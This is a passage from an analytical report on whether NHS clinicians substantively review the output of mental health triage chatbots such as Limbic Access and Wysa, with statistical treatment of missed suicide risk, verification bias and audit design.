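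The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when clinicians could see the extra questionnaire. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the questionnaire had no effect.

| | Main problem | Two most likely problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right questionnaire (20 referrals) | +9.1 (p = 0.0004) | +3.5 (p = 0.26) |
| Wrong questionnaire (20 referrals) | −2.2 (p = 0.23) | +0.5 (p = 0.87) |
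| All 40 referrals | +4.4 (p = 0.021) | +1.8 (p = 0.37) |

On average, the right questionnaire helped each clinician get nearly two more referrals right out of 20, while the wrong one reduced the number by less than half a referral. Limbic concluded that the extra information does not bias clinicians even when the algorithm is wrong, but the figures don't support so firm a conclusion. Given how much the 40 clinicians varied, the true effect of a wrong questionnaire could plausibly be anything from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of one or two. The Liverpool team's main text describes all the results for the main problem as statistically significant, but its table shows that the effect of the wrong questionnaire was not. The reported overall gain of 4.4 points is also odd, since the average of +9.1 and −2.2 is about 3.5.

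Even a loss of six points would be far smaller than the drop among radiologists who got wrong suggestions about mammograms. But a wrong questionnaire is a fairly mild mistake. If the software gives a social anxiety questionnaire to someone with PTSD and the person scores low, the clinician has still learned something true. The clinicians had also just been trained and knew they were being tested. However, the test took place before the model went into use in January 2023, so its suggestions cannot have influenced the diagnoses that Limbic used as the standard.

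The test was about naming the problem, and the Liverpool team's results tables include no test in which the risk flag was wrong or missing. David Clark, NHS England's clinical adviser for the programme, asked NICE whether the tools' risk flags might give assessors a false sense of security, so that they would not fully assess people flagged as low risk. In reply, the Liverpool team edited its description of the products but cited no evidence on the question.

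### Two minutes of reading

Limbic's browser extension records how long clinicians spend on a referral. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 38 clinicians spent an average of 1 minute 53 seconds, give or take 1 minute 47 seconds. The spread is almost as large as the average, which usually means a few long times have pulled the average up, so many referrals probably took much less time. Limbic could not tell whether clinicians read the referral before the call or during it. Wysa had no data on reading time.

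Two minutes may be enough. A PWP could read Dana's whole description, notice that "better without me" conflicts with a score of 0 on item 9, and close the report within a minute. Another could study the scores for five minutes and then ask her a leading question. Reading time shows that clinicians open the report, but they re-examine its findings on the call.

According to the Liverpool team, one expert estimated that reviewing a referral at triage took five minutes with Limbic Access and three without. This seems to show that the chatbot makes staff read more, but the estimate doesn't cover preparing an assessment, and the two figures may be the wrong way round. The same expert told NICE's reviewers that the tool makes triage quicker. The expert also gave a minute for reading questionnaires without the tool and "NA" with it, although at that service only people who use the chatbot fill in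 questionnaires when they refer themselves.

### Why assessments are shorter

Rollwage and colleagues compared 64,862 patients at Everyturn and found that first assessments averaged 41.6 minutes for people who came through the chatbot and 54.4 minutes for everyone else. Limbic attributes 8.5 minutes of the 12.7-minute saving to information the chatbot had already collected, and the other 4.2 to better preparation, because clinicians have the extra anxiety questionnaires and the suggested problems in front of them.

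Clinicians' use of suggested problems to prepare cannot explain the 4.2 minutes in this study. The data come from November 2021 to August 2022, when Limbic Access had no machine-learning model and so gave clinicians no suggested problems.

The 8.5 minutes is also uncertain. Limbic measured how long patients took to complete the chatbot's demographic questions (3.9 minutes) and questionnaires (4.6 minutes), and assumed a clinician would need the same time. An expert whose service uses Limbic Access gave NICE different estimates. Without the tool, clinicians spent about 5 minutes on demographic details and 10 on questionnaires. With it, they spent 1 minute on the details and up to 10 on the questionnaires, depending on whether the patient had already filled them in. By those estimates, the chatbot saves between 4 and 14 minutes on data collection alone, which could explain all of the 12.7 minutes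 or leave almost 9 unexplained.

If any time saving remains, it could be due to less questioning as easily as to better preparation. A PWP who reads that a patient drinks little and has no suicidal thoughts can finish sooner by not asking about either.

Booking practice could account for much of the difference without any change in how clinicians work. Everyturn booked shorter assessments for milder cases, which it could do only for people whose severity it knew in advance. Chatbot users who answered the clinical questions had assessments averaging 40.6 minutes, while those who skipped them averaged 52.8, close to the figure for people who never used the chatbot. Rollwage and colleagues see this as evidence that the clinical information makes assessments more efficient, but the gap could also arise because people who skipped the questions gave the service no reason to book them a short appointment.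 If a service booked 55 minutes for everyone else and split chatbot users evenly between 55 and 30 minutes, the chatbot users' average would fall to 42.5 minutes even if no clinician worked faster or dropped a question.

The researchers adjusted for severity, and Limbic says the saving barely changed, at 12.65 minutes. However, they measured severity by the treatment step the service assigned to each patient, and that step normally depends on the assessment. If a clinician missed how ill someone was because the assessment was short, and so chose a lower step, the adjustment would count that person as a mild case.

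The service that used Wysa's tool to halve the booked length of most of its appointments did so between October 2023 and June 2024. Limbic, a competitor of Wysa, fairly objected that booked slots don't show how long appointments lasted, and that some people may have needed longer or additional assessments. Wysa reported early signs from one contract that its users needed fewer second triage appointments than similar people who had used a web form, but NICE's papers give no numbers. Wysa also said that most of the 28 services it works with do not judge the tool by time saved, and instead use the information to ask more about areas of concern or to start work on the patient's goals. That would be substantive review if it happens as described.

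Clark pointed out that for a significant minority of patients, the assessment continues in a second session because the assessor's supervisor raises further questions. Estimates based on a single session may therefore exaggerate the time saved. The supervisor may also catch something that the chatbot and the clinician both missed, but a supervisor who hears only what the clinician recorded may not know what to ask.

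### What staff said they stopped asking

The most direct evidence about the call itself comes from staff comments at Mind Matters, the Surrey service. The NHS trust that runs it surveyed staff in 2021 and 2022, and NICE's papers reproduce some of the replies.

One person in 2021 said the tool made no difference because, after the wait, they had to "still ask all the same questions". Another said it helped by identifying risk and recreational drug use but saved no time, because they then had to assess both. This clinician thought the tool would save time if "it highlights the absence of risk". In the 2022 survey, a PWP wrote that Limbic covers the screening questions and that, if the answers raise no concerns, "there isn't the need to ask those additional questions". Another asked fewer questions unless the chatbot's information was incomplete.

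So some clinicians re-examine what the chatbot reports and others do not. The comments also suggest that whether they do depends on the patient's answer. A clinician has more to ask about after a worrying answer, and may drop the subject after a reassuring one. A PWP who worked this way would question someone who had answered "nearly every day" to item 9, but might not question Dana, who answered "not at all".

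The comments don't show how common this is, because the trust did not report how many people replied. They also don't show which questions the PWP left out. Not asking again about a long-term illness is usually a sensible way to save time, but sceptics fear that clinicians will also not ask again about suicide. In the 2022 survey, 88% of the PWPs who replied agreed or partly agreed that the chatbot had shortened assessments, and half estimated that it saved 10 to 15 minutes.

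An expert told NICE's reviewers that another service uses a shorter assessment template for patients who come through Limbic Access. The template may be shorter only because clinicians no longer have to collect addresses and medical history. But if a service removed a risk question, skipping it would become standard in every assessment that uses the template, rather than one clinician's choice.

### Fewer changes of treatment

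Limbic also cites the rate of treatment changes at Everyturn, which was 45% lower in the chatbot group (5.8% against 10.5%). The company presents this as evidence that assessments had become more accurate, since a patient who starts at the right level of treatment is less likely to need a change.

But a patient moves only if somebody notices that the level is wrong:

changes of level = patients who start at the wrong level × share whom staff move

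Suppose 15 of every 100 patients start at the wrong level and staff move 70% of them, making 10.5 changes. If better assessment reduced the number who start at the wrong level to 8.3 and staff still moved 70% of them, there would be 5.8 changes. There would also be 5.8 if 15 patients still started at the wrong level but staff moved only 39% of them, perhaps because the chatbot's report made the original decision look well founded.

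The chatbot group recovered more often, which counts against the second explanation, because people left on the wrong treatment should do worse. A third explanation, that the chatbot group had milder problems and more motivation, fits both results. Under stepped care, such a group will recover more often and move between treatments less often, however well the service assessed them.

Rollwage and colleagues also found no detectable difference in changes of level between chatbot users who answered the clinical questions and those who skipped them (p = 0.86). If the clinical information had cut the rate of changes, the 153 people who skipped the questions should have had about 16 changes instead of 9. A difference that size could go undetected in such a small group, so the result does not support the claim that the information had an effect, but does not rule it out.

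### How 131 practitioners rated their own assessments

In their 2026 survey, Mircea and colleagues asked 131 PWPs about their assessments over the previous 30 days. Each practitioner first rated assessments for which they had the chatbot's information, then answered the same questions about assessments without it. Comparing each practitioner's two sets of ratings controls for some practitioners being naturally more confident or more anxious than others. Ratings ran from 0 to 6, and the effect is given in standard deviations.

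| | With the chatbot's information | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (for example, feeling confident and not stressed) | 4.7 | 3.8 | 0.77 |
| How easy the tasks of assessment felt | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.42 |
| Mental load | 3.5 | 3.9 | −0.48 |

These effects are moderate to large. PWPs have high rates of burnout, and a tool that makes their stressful job more bearable is worth having for that reason alone. Patients may also do better if their PWPs are less exhausted.

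The survey provides much less evidence about the quality of review. Mircea and colleagues call their second measure "task performance", but practitioners rated how easy each task was, not how well they did it. One of the seven tasks was conducting a risk assessment, which might feel easier because the practitioner knew what to ask about or because they asked less. Either explanation fits the biggest improvements, which were in feeling prepared and finishing on time. Confidence is not a good sign of accuracy either, since clinicians in the antidepressant and autism experiments were confident even when the software had misled them.

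Nearly 91% of the practitioners had been in post for less than five years, and more than half for less than two. This is typical of the workforce, so the results probably apply to the people who do most of these assessments. Experiments suggest that these less experienced practitioners are also the most easily misled. Practitioners who did more assessments each week reported a bigger gain in ease. A good summary is most useful to them, but they also have the most reason to skip a question that it seems to answer.

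Several features of the design could have inflated the differences. The questions about the chatbot always came first, everyone knew which product the survey was about, and Limbic's researchers wrote the paper. At Everyturn, patients who referred themselves online had milder problems, so such patients may also be easier to assess. Mircea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they had no objective measure of accuracy, duration or patient outcomes. They suggest that future studies track time and analyse transcripts of assessments.

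### When the clinician's answer becomes the test of the software

Studies of the software's accuracy usually compare its suggestion with a clinician's diagnosis. This is a reasonable test if the clinician has not seen the suggestion. If they have, some of the agreement may come from clinicians copying the software, which would make it seem more accurate than it is.

Suppose clinicians accept the suggestion without question for a share *s* of patients. For the rest they form their own view, and agree with the software at a rate *a*. Then:

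measured agreement = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*

If a service measures its chatbot's accuracy by how often clinicians agree with it, the chatbot will seem more accurate when clinicians accept more of its suggestions without checking them. If clinicians working alone would agree with the chatbot 70% of the time, measured agreement is 70% when they check every suggestion and 82% when they accept 40% of suggestions without checking. If they accept every suggestion, agreement is 100%, even for a chatbot that picks conditions at random.

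Limbic's figures allow a rough check on whether this has happened. In historical records, where clinicians presumably had no suggestion to copy, the clinician's diagnosis was among the model's top two for 93.5% of people. Among 890 users of the live system, it was 92.5%. If clinicians had started accepting 40% of suggestions outright, the figure would be about 96% under the formula, and a rise of that size would probably be visible despite chance variation. For about 67 of the 890 people, the clinician recorded a condition outside the model's top two. PWPs therefore do not appear to copy the software's suggestions wholesale.

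However, the check can miss a lot of copying. The figure doesn't change if a clinician who would have chosen the model's second suggestion switches to its first after reading the report. The patients also differed between the two datasets, and models often do slightly worse on new patients, which could hide some copying. The check also covers only diagnosis, and clinicians could diagnose quite independently but still accept the absence of a risk flag.

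The same doubt applies to Limbic's comparison with end-of-treatment diagnoses, in which the model did better than the clinicians who made the first assessment. Limbic did not tell NICE whether those clinicians, or the therapists who made the final diagnosis, had seen the model's suggestion. The comparison favours the model if the therapists had seen it, and the clinicians if the therapists had seen only the first diagnosis and tended to keep it. In either case, Clark told NICE, none of the studies Limbic had cited could establish whether its tool made assessments more or less accurate, because none used an independent diagnostic interview as the standard.

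A randomised trial (NCT05495126) has the same weakness so far. Limbic was running it with 5,030 patients, despite its doubts about such trials. The trial compares the current version of Limbic Access with the earlier version, which had no extra anxiety questionnaires, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. In a preliminary analysis that Limbic gave NICE, clinicians diagnosed specific anxiety disorders significantly more often with the current version (p < 0.01), which the company calls a higher detection rate.

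Because the trial was randomised, the questionnaires probably caused the increase, and no other study of the tool can establish this as firmly. Many of the extra diagnoses were probably right, since services often mistake PTSD or social anxiety disorder for depression. But the trial does not show that they were right, because the detection rate would also rise if the software suggested social anxiety disorder too often and clinicians accepted those suggestions.

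### Measuring whether review is substantive

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of the software's suggestions that clinicians change. It is easy to calculate because the patient record already holds both the suggestion and the diagnosis. A rate close to zero over thousands of patients would be a warning that clinicians may be accepting suggestions without re-examining them, but the overall rate can mislead. In the following invented example, the software is right about 160 patients and wrong about 40.

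| How the clinicians work | Right suggestions changed (of 160) | Wrong suggestions changed (of 40) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They question the patient and weigh the answers | 10 | 30 | 20% |
| They change suggestions at random | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| They accept almost everything | 2 | 2 | 2% |

Clinicians in the top two rows have the same override rate, but only those in the top row are catching the software's mistakes. To tell the two groups apart, a service has to know which suggestions were wrong. This requires another clinician to assess a random sample of the same patients without seeing the chatbot's report or the first clinician's notes. For diagnosis, this second assessment could be the structured interview that NICE's evidence plan already proposes.

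A clinician in effect overrides the chatbot on risk by recording suicidal thoughts when it raised no flag. If this almost never happens, either the chatbot misses hardly anyone or the clinicians have stopped asking. It would help to have a second clinician make blind calls to a sample of unflagged patients within a day or two of the first call. Even careful clinicians will sometimes get different answers, because patients' thoughts change and some patients find one person easier to talk to than another. The service should therefore make the same second calls to patients who did not use the chatbot, and compare how often the two clinicians disagree in each group.

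Recordings of assessments, made with patients' consent, would show what PWPs ask. A reviewer could note whether the PWP asked an open question about suicide and whether it came before or after any mention of the chatbot's answer. The reviewer could then compare recordings to see whether PWPs asked the question less often when the report contained no flag. Even 100 recordings would show more about how clinicians review the chatbot's findings than the durations of 64,862 assessments.

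A randomised study within each service could test whether the report changes what clinicians find. Clark told NICE that randomising patients within services is perfectly possible, and the Liverpool team added it to its list of suitable designs. Everyone in the study would use the chatbot, so differences in who chooses to use it could not explain the result. Staff would still act on urgent flags immediately. For half the patients, chosen at random, the PWP would read the report before the call. For the other half, the PWP would assess the patient and record a first opinion, then open the report before the call ended. If PWPs found fewer risks that the chatbot had not flagged when they read the report first, reading it first would be discouraging them from looking.

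Limbic could also repeat its 2022 test with risk flags. The company would need example referrals containing indirect remarks like Dana's, with the flag removed from half of them, and actors to play the patients on the telephone. No real patient would be in danger, and the test would include the conversation that written cases leave out.

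## What the NHS evaluations report about missed risk

A careful clinician can catch some of the risk a chatbot misses, but the more people at risk the software fails to flag, the more the clinician has to catch. NICE's reviewers at the University of Liverpool found 13 sources with relevant results for Limbic Access and Wysa's tool, and none lists missed risk among its outcomes.

### What the 13 sources measured

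The Liverpool team recorded the outcomes each source reported. The last column of the table shows whether those outcomes include a count of missed risk, false alarms, incidents or deaths.

| Source | Who took part | What it measured | Missed risk, false alarms, incidents or deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollwage and colleagues (2023) | 64,862 patients and 32 former patients | Assessment length, waits, drop-out, changes of treatment, recovery | None listed |
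| Habicht and colleagues (2024) | About 129,400 referrals and 42,332 comments | Number of referrals, patient feedback | None listed |
| Mind Matters validation study (2022) | Staff and users of one service | Staff time, access, patient experience, assessment length | None listed, but one measure concerns the response to early risk |
| Limbic's first usability test (2022) | 16 patients, 15 clinicians | Experience of a demonstration version | None listed |
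| Limbic's second usability test (2022) | 16 patients, 40 clinicians | Accuracy in naming the problem, user experience | None listed |
| Limbic's survey of PWPs (2024) | 74 PWPs | Wellbeing, strain, mental load, ease of tasks | None listed |
| Limbic's patient feedback report (2023) | 17,931 users | Rating of the referral process | None listed, but 0.8% said they needed a human immediately |
| Limbic's tests of its model (2024) | 21,725 people | Whether the diagnosis was in the model's top two | None listed |
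| Limbic's two replies to NICE's questions | Several datasets | Completion, drop-out, staff time, diagnosis, recovery, cost | None listed |
| Wysa's three submissions | Up to 186,179 referrals | Completion, satisfaction, appointment length, cost | None listed |

Some of these studies could not have measured missed risk. In Limbic's first usability test, patients already in therapy imagined referring themselves, so the test involved no real referrals. The study by Rollwage and colleagues included 21,568 people who had used the chatbot. If, hypothetically, one in 50 of them was at serious risk, the group included about 430 such people, enough for a useful estimate of how many the software flagged. The study could therefore have measured missed risk, but the researchers studied efficiency and treatment results instead.

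The listed outcomes also leave out the number of referrals that either tool flagged, which services could take from their own records. That number would show how much work the flags create and whether a service's settings produced hardly any flags, but it would not reveal missed risk.

### Safety in the scope and the evidence plan

In its December 2024 scope, NICE chose outcomes covering accuracy, acceptability, staff time, users' experience and cost. One outcome, "quality and accuracy of the data", could have included the accuracy of the risk flag, but the Liverpool team found no agreed definition of "quality" or "accuracy", and each company supplied its own. Limbic's definition was mostly about identifying the right diagnosis, while Wysa's was about how clinicians use the information to make assessments more efficient.

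The "Risk management" section of the NICE scope deals mainly with privacy and data security. In it, NICE also asks for validated questionnaires, so that misinterpreted answers do not lead to inappropriate referrals. The scope lists clinical safety among the costs, as the expense of meeting the NHS standard for manufacturers. Yet the period NICE chose to study runs from referral to the end of the first assessment, which includes the whole wait, when a missed flag matters most.

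The evidence generation plan of July 2025 did not fill this gap. NICE asks for sensitivity and specificity only for the problems the software suggests, and again lists safety assurance as a cost. One expert who advised the Liverpool team had named digital clinical safety among the most important outcomes to measure. The expert also worried that national training for Clinical Safety Officers concentrates on technology for physical health, and asked whether services understand the safety standards they are legally required to meet.

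The companies could add a test of the risk flag without designing a new study. The plan suggests checking diagnoses with an interview such as the Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview, which already has a section on suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Researchers could compare the answers with the chatbot's flags for the same patients. They would have to hold the interview soon after the referral, before the patient's state of mind changed. They would also need a lot of patients, because if one in 50 were at serious risk, a study of 500 would include only ten such people.

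NICE lists four studies already under way, three from Limbic and one from Wysa, but they have other aims. Their stated outcomes include symptom scores, diagnosis, recovery, waiting times, assessment length, drop-out and quality of life. Wysa's trial has 100 participants, far too few to count rare harms. Limbic planned to include 300,000 people in one of its studies, which continues the work of Rollwage and colleagues, and to finish it in December 2025. That study is the only one of the four large enough to provide much evidence about rare events such as suicide, if Limbic linked its data to hospital and death records.

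### The risk measure in the Mind Matters study

Mind Matters, the Surrey service, came closest to measuring safety. Its 2022 study compared the year before July 2021 with the year after. The planned measures included "responsiveness for early stages of risk" and whether the chatbot safely directed people under the age limit to suitable services.

The Liverpool team reports no finding on either measure in its main account of the results. It reports that self-referrals rose, 89% of users gave positive feedback and most staff thought assessments had become shorter. One psychological wellbeing practitioner felt more prepared for assessments because of the information the chatbot had collected, but did not mention risk in that comment.

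The trust could not compare risk before and after the chatbot arrived, because the only earlier data the service had collected was the number of self-referrals. This was partly why the trust called its work a validation study rather than an evaluation. Without earlier data, nobody could tell whether staff had become quicker to respond to people in danger. The interviews could not show this either, since they involved only three or four members of staff (NICE's papers give both numbers).

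Responsiveness appears from its name to measure how quickly staff act when they see a warning, so even a good result would not have shown how much risk was missed. A service could telephone every flagged patient within an hour and still know nothing about the patients the software failed to flag.

### The users who needed a human immediately

Limbic's feedback report covers 17,931 people who rated the referral process after using the chatbot. Of these, 94.3% found it helpful and 4.9% wanted more information or support. The remaining 0.8%, about 143 people, found it unhelpful and wrote that they needed immediate human attention.

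Counting all 143 as missed risk would be wrong. Some may have been in crisis, while others may just have wanted to talk to a person instead of typing. The software may also have flagged some of them correctly and told them to call the emergency services, which a frightened person could well find unhelpful. The Liverpool team does not report in its summary how many were flagged or whether anyone telephoned them.

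If Limbic can match the feedback to the referrals, it could check with little work which of these people had been flagged for risk. Comments from the flagged group would show how people experience the crisis message. A search for missed risk would naturally start with the people who weren't flagged, and a clinician could read all their referrals in a few days. Services could also treat such a comment as a reason to call the person the same day.

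The 0.8% may not apply to everyone who uses the chatbot, because people choose whether to leave feedback. Somebody in serious distress may close the page before reaching the feedback question, and dissatisfied users may be more likely than others to comment. If the rate did apply to everyone, the 350,000 referrals that Limbic had processed by early 2025 would include 2,800 people asking for immediate human attention.

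Wysa's feedback is even harder to interpret. In one service, 2.3% of users answered "No" when the chatbot asked whether it had been able to help, but NICE's summary does not give their reasons.

### People whom the chatbot directs elsewhere

One expert told the Liverpool team that a digital front door had directed 664 people to other services since its launch, out of 3,301 referrals. The expert described this as a benefit because a clinician no longer had to read those referrals, check each person against SystmOne (an electronic patient record system) and write to them.

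Those checks took time, but they gave a clinician the chance to notice something worrying, such as a recent overdose that was in the person's existing record but that they had not mentioned on the form. Because the chatbot usually checks age and GP location before it asks any clinical questions, it may give a suicidal person who lives outside the service's area a link to another service without flagging them. If one in 50 of the 664 was at serious risk, that would be 13 people.

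The companies told NICE's committee that their tools do not automatically exclude anyone. This is consistent with the expert's figures if people can still telephone the service after the chatbot directs them elsewhere. The figures do not show how many people did so, or how many reached the other service. The Liverpool team recommended that future studies count the people whom services direct elsewhere, but the evidence plan does not list that count among the data to collect.

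More seriously, NICE's scope reports that some areas use digital tools to let people start digital therapy before a clinician has assessed them, which breaks the rules in the NHS manual. It does not name the areas or the products. If the software missed a person's risk, they could begin treatment in these areas without a clinician ever having asked about it.

### What the finding of no harms rests on

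The Liverpool team found no reports of harm to patients or clinicians in the clinical evidence it reviewed, and no evidence quantifying the potential harms. The absence of reported harm is therefore only slightly reassuring, because sources that do not measure harm will rarely report any.

The team searched published research thoroughly. It covered medical and psychological databases such as MEDLINE, Embase and PsycInfo, two economic databases, clinical trial registers, Google Scholar and the companies' websites. The databases produced 1,174 results, and the team found another 126 records elsewhere. It was also willing to include letters and opinions that identified a possible harm. But none of the sources it searched collects reports of patient safety incidents, problems with medical devices or coroners' concerns, so its conclusion does not cover those records.

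The papers describe one regulatory finding about safety, the MHRA's decision on Censeo. It concerned inadequate evidence for the product and did not involve a report of patient harm.

NICE tells users of its guidance to report problems with medical devices to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. This works best when a fault is visible, for example when a chatbot crashes or sends a referral to the wrong service. If a chatbot fails to flag a patient who later attempts suicide, someone has to connect the two events before they can report them. The hospital that treats the patient may not know they used a chatbot. Staff at the mental health service may know, but they may see nothing to report if the patient had denied suicidal thoughts and was recorded as low risk.

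Coroners can examine a single death in much more detail. In England and Wales, a coroner who thinks that action could prevent future deaths must send a report to an organisation with the power to act. The report could establish what a person typed, what the software did with it and who read the result. It could prove that a dangerous failure had happened, but not how often such failures happen, because it would not cover the other people who used the tool.

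### Why checking only flagged patients hides the misses

Suppose a service receives 10,000 chatbot referrals in a year and the software flags 600 of them. Clinicians telephone all 600 within a day and find that 170 are at serious risk. The service now knows the following:

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (600) | 170 | 430 |
| Not flagged (9,400) | Unknown | Unknown |

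About 28% of the flags were right, and the service can use this to plan its staffing. It cannot calculate sensitivity, which requires the number in the bottom left of the table:

sensitivity = 170 ÷ (170 + people at risk whom the software did not flag)

Calls to flagged patients would give the same results whether the software missed 30 people (85% sensitivity) or 170 (50% sensitivity).

Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when researchers check the true condition of some people and not others, and the test result influences whom they check. The bias remains even if clinicians later discover some of the missed cases during ordinary assessments, because a service can count only the cases that somebody finds. If clinicians find a share *r* of the people whom the software missed, then:

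apparent sensitivity = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

Here *s* is the software's true sensitivity. If clinicians never ask unflagged patients about suicide, *r* is zero and the software appears to have caught every patient at risk. A service that reviewed its chatbot this way would find the highest apparent sensitivity where its clinicians were least careful.

### How many people remain unidentified

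The same quantities give the number of people at risk whom neither the software nor a clinician identifies:

missed = *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*)

*N* is the number of referrals and *p* is the share of people at serious risk. In the invented service, *N* is 10,000 and *p* is 2%, so 200 people are at risk. If the software's sensitivity is 85%, it misses 30 of them. What happens next depends on the assessment:

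| Share of the software's misses that clinicians find (*r*) | Found at assessment | Still missed | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 24 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 21 | 9 | 89% |

The first row shows the worst case of nominal review, and the last shows fairly good substantive review. They differ by 21 people a year in a single service. No published figure for either tool shows which row is closest to reality, or whether 85% is a reasonable guess for the software.

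If clinicians simply accept the chatbot's results, so that their review is nominal, the chatbot reduces missed risk only if it detects more people than clinicians would have found without it. In the table, a service with nominal review would miss 30 of the 200 people at risk, provided that staff reach everyone the chatbot flags. If clinicians working without a chatbot find 70% of the 200, they miss 60, so even nominal review is an improvement. But if they find 90%, they miss only 20, and the service that relies on the chatbot does worse.

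Improving the software might not help if clinicians then check less carefully. Suppose 200 patients are at risk and the software's sensitivity rises from 85% to 90%, so that it misses 20 of them instead of 30. If clinicians respond by asking fewer questions and find only 20% of the missed patients instead of 70%, the number still missed after review rises from 9 to 16.

*r* is probably lower in practice than a clinician's general skill would suggest, because people who hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot may also hide them from a clinician, and others never attend. If one in five of the people the chatbot missed does not attend, and clinicians identify 70% of those who do, *r* falls to 0.56 and 13 people remain unidentified.

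If they waited the 2024/25 mean of 21.5 days, the 30 people the software missed would also spend that time without anyone at the service knowing they were in danger. In NICE's survey of people who had used NHS Talking Therapies, 77% said they had received no help with their symptoms while waiting for an assessment. Patient experts told the committee that delays can increase suicidal thoughts.

An average sensitivity can also hide a group for whom the software works badly. The Liverpool team warned that chatbots may misinterpret people from different linguistic backgrounds. In the invented service, suppose the software detects 88% of those at risk among the 9,000 people who write fluent English, but only 58% among the 1,000 who do not. Overall sensitivity is still 85%, but the software misses about 8 at-risk people in every 1,000 in the smaller group and 2 or 3 in every 1,000 in the larger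 one. The Liverpool team found that studies rarely reported outcomes separately by group, so such a difference could easily go unnoticed.

### Auditing people without a flag

A service can fill in the bottom row of the table by telephoning a random sample of unflagged people soon after they refer themselves. It first has to define serious risk, for example as any situation in which a clinician would act the same day. Most samples will contain few people at serious risk, and a small sample may contain none.

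An audit that finds no missed risk can only set an upper limit on how common missed risk is. If a share *q* of unflagged people are at serious risk, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is (1 − *q*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if a service audits a random sample of *n* unflagged people and finds none at serious risk, it can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

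For the invented service, with 9,400 unflagged people and 170 correct flags, a clean audit would establish the following:

| Unflagged people called, none at serious risk | Upper limit on the share missed | Most people missed, of 9,400 | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 282 | 38% |
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 95% |

An audit of 300 calls that finds no missed cases gives a manager limited reassurance. If the software had missed 30 people, an audit of that size would still find none of them 38% of the time.

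These limits assume that the auditing clinicians recognise everyone at risk. If they recognise only 70%, the upper limit rises to about 4.3 ÷ *n*, and the lowest plausible sensitivity after 1,000 calls that find no missed risk falls from 86% to about 81%. The audit therefore benefits more from an experienced clinician with time for an open conversation than from a larger number of hurried calls.

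A thousand ten-minute calls would take 167 hours, or about nine weeks of a full-time PWP's patient contact. That is a lot for one service, but services that use the same software with the same flagging rules could share the work. NICE's papers report 155 NHS Talking Therapies services, and about 40% of them, or 62, were using Limbic Access in early 2025. If each called one randomly chosen unflagged person a week, they would make more than 3,200 calls in a year. The result would be an average across services, so a serious problem at one of them could still go unnoticed.

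## What other mental health services and tests have measured

Several services outside the NHS have compared their software's flags with a person's judgement, and one chatbot maker has looked for risk in conversations its software did not flag. Most of these comparisons rely on what people typed, so they can show that software missed a remark like Dana's, but not that someone chose not to mention suicidal thoughts.

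### A psychiatrist rates the same answers

*Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI triage on a hospital's outpatient psychiatry waiting list in Kingston, Ontario, between October 2023 and March 2024. In the trial, 101 patients typed or dictated an account of their problems into the Online Psychotherapy Tool (OPTT) and completed the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a short suicide questionnaire. The software then recommended an intensity of care and an online therapy programme.

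A psychiatrist read the same material and recommended an intensity before seeing the software's recommendation, so could not have copied it. The two recommendations matched for 72 patients.

| Psychiatrist's rating | Patients | Software agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 29 | 23 |
| Moderate | 51 | 43 |
| Severe | 18 | 3 |
| Not enough information | 3 | 3 |

Rating every patient moderate would have agreed with the psychiatrist 51 times. The software did worst with the severe cases, rating 12 of the 18 moderate. In this programme, a severe rating meant seeing a psychiatrist within one month, and a moderate rating meant within three. The software did not choose the right therapy programme for any of the four patients with OCD.

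In a preliminary analysis, the software gave its top suggestion a probability above 40% in 65% of cases, and in those cases it matched the psychiatrist more than 90% of the time. It matched the psychiatrist in only 71% of cases overall, so it matched in at most about 37% of the cases where the probability was 40% or lower. A service could withhold the suggestion from the clinician when its probability is low.

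When a patient's answers suggested high risk, OPTT gave the patient crisis information and alerted a psychiatrist and a nurse, who contacted the patient. The clinical team identified three high-risk patients, and the software had flagged all three. But with so few cases, the software's true sensitivity could be as low as 29%. Only one psychiatrist rated the patients, so it is also unclear how often a second would have disagreed.

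### From a flag to a conversation

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) launched a chatbot for its 34,790 employees in April 2020. In *Meeting the Behavioral Health Needs of Health Care Workers During COVID-19*, Jackson-Triche, Vetal and colleagues (2023) explain that its designers cared more about not missing anyone who needed help than about avoiding false alarms. Near the start, the chatbot asked simple yes-or-no questions about danger, and it directed people who gave inconsistent answers to more intensive help. Under a rule like that, Dana's remark about the children would outweigh her answer of "not at all".

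By May 2022, 3,785 employees had used the chatbot. It told 89 of them to call the emergency services or go to an emergency department, 62 because of suicidal thoughts and 27 because they or a child were unsafe. Of the 1,783 who reported distress, 708 asked for in-person services, and 630 of these left contact details for a navigator. Navigators were unlicensed staff in the psychiatry department who aimed to call back within 48 hours. The published results do not include how many people they reached. Users were anonymous until they were referred to a navigator, so staff could not check on the 89 who were told to seek emergency help. No one looked for people at risk whom the chatbot had missed.

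Glasner, Michero and Stewart did count the people reached in their trial, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (published October 2026). They tested a wellbeing chatbot called Sona with adults recruited through online research panels. If someone answered item 9 with anything except "not at all", the system alerted a team of counsellors, who phoned the person to ask more about suicide. In the second phase, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and could raise an alert.

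The counsellors first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average. But they reached only 25 of 81 people in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second, when they could also send text messages.

NHS services will probably reach a larger share of people, because someone who has just asked for treatment is more likely to answer the telephone than a research volunteer. Even so, a correct flag achieves little if the person doesn't answer. In the invented service with 200 people at serious risk, the software flagged 170. If staff reached 42% of those, they would speak to about 72 people before the assessment, and the other 128 would wait for it without having spoken to anyone.

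### Crisis messages at Cerebral and Supportiv

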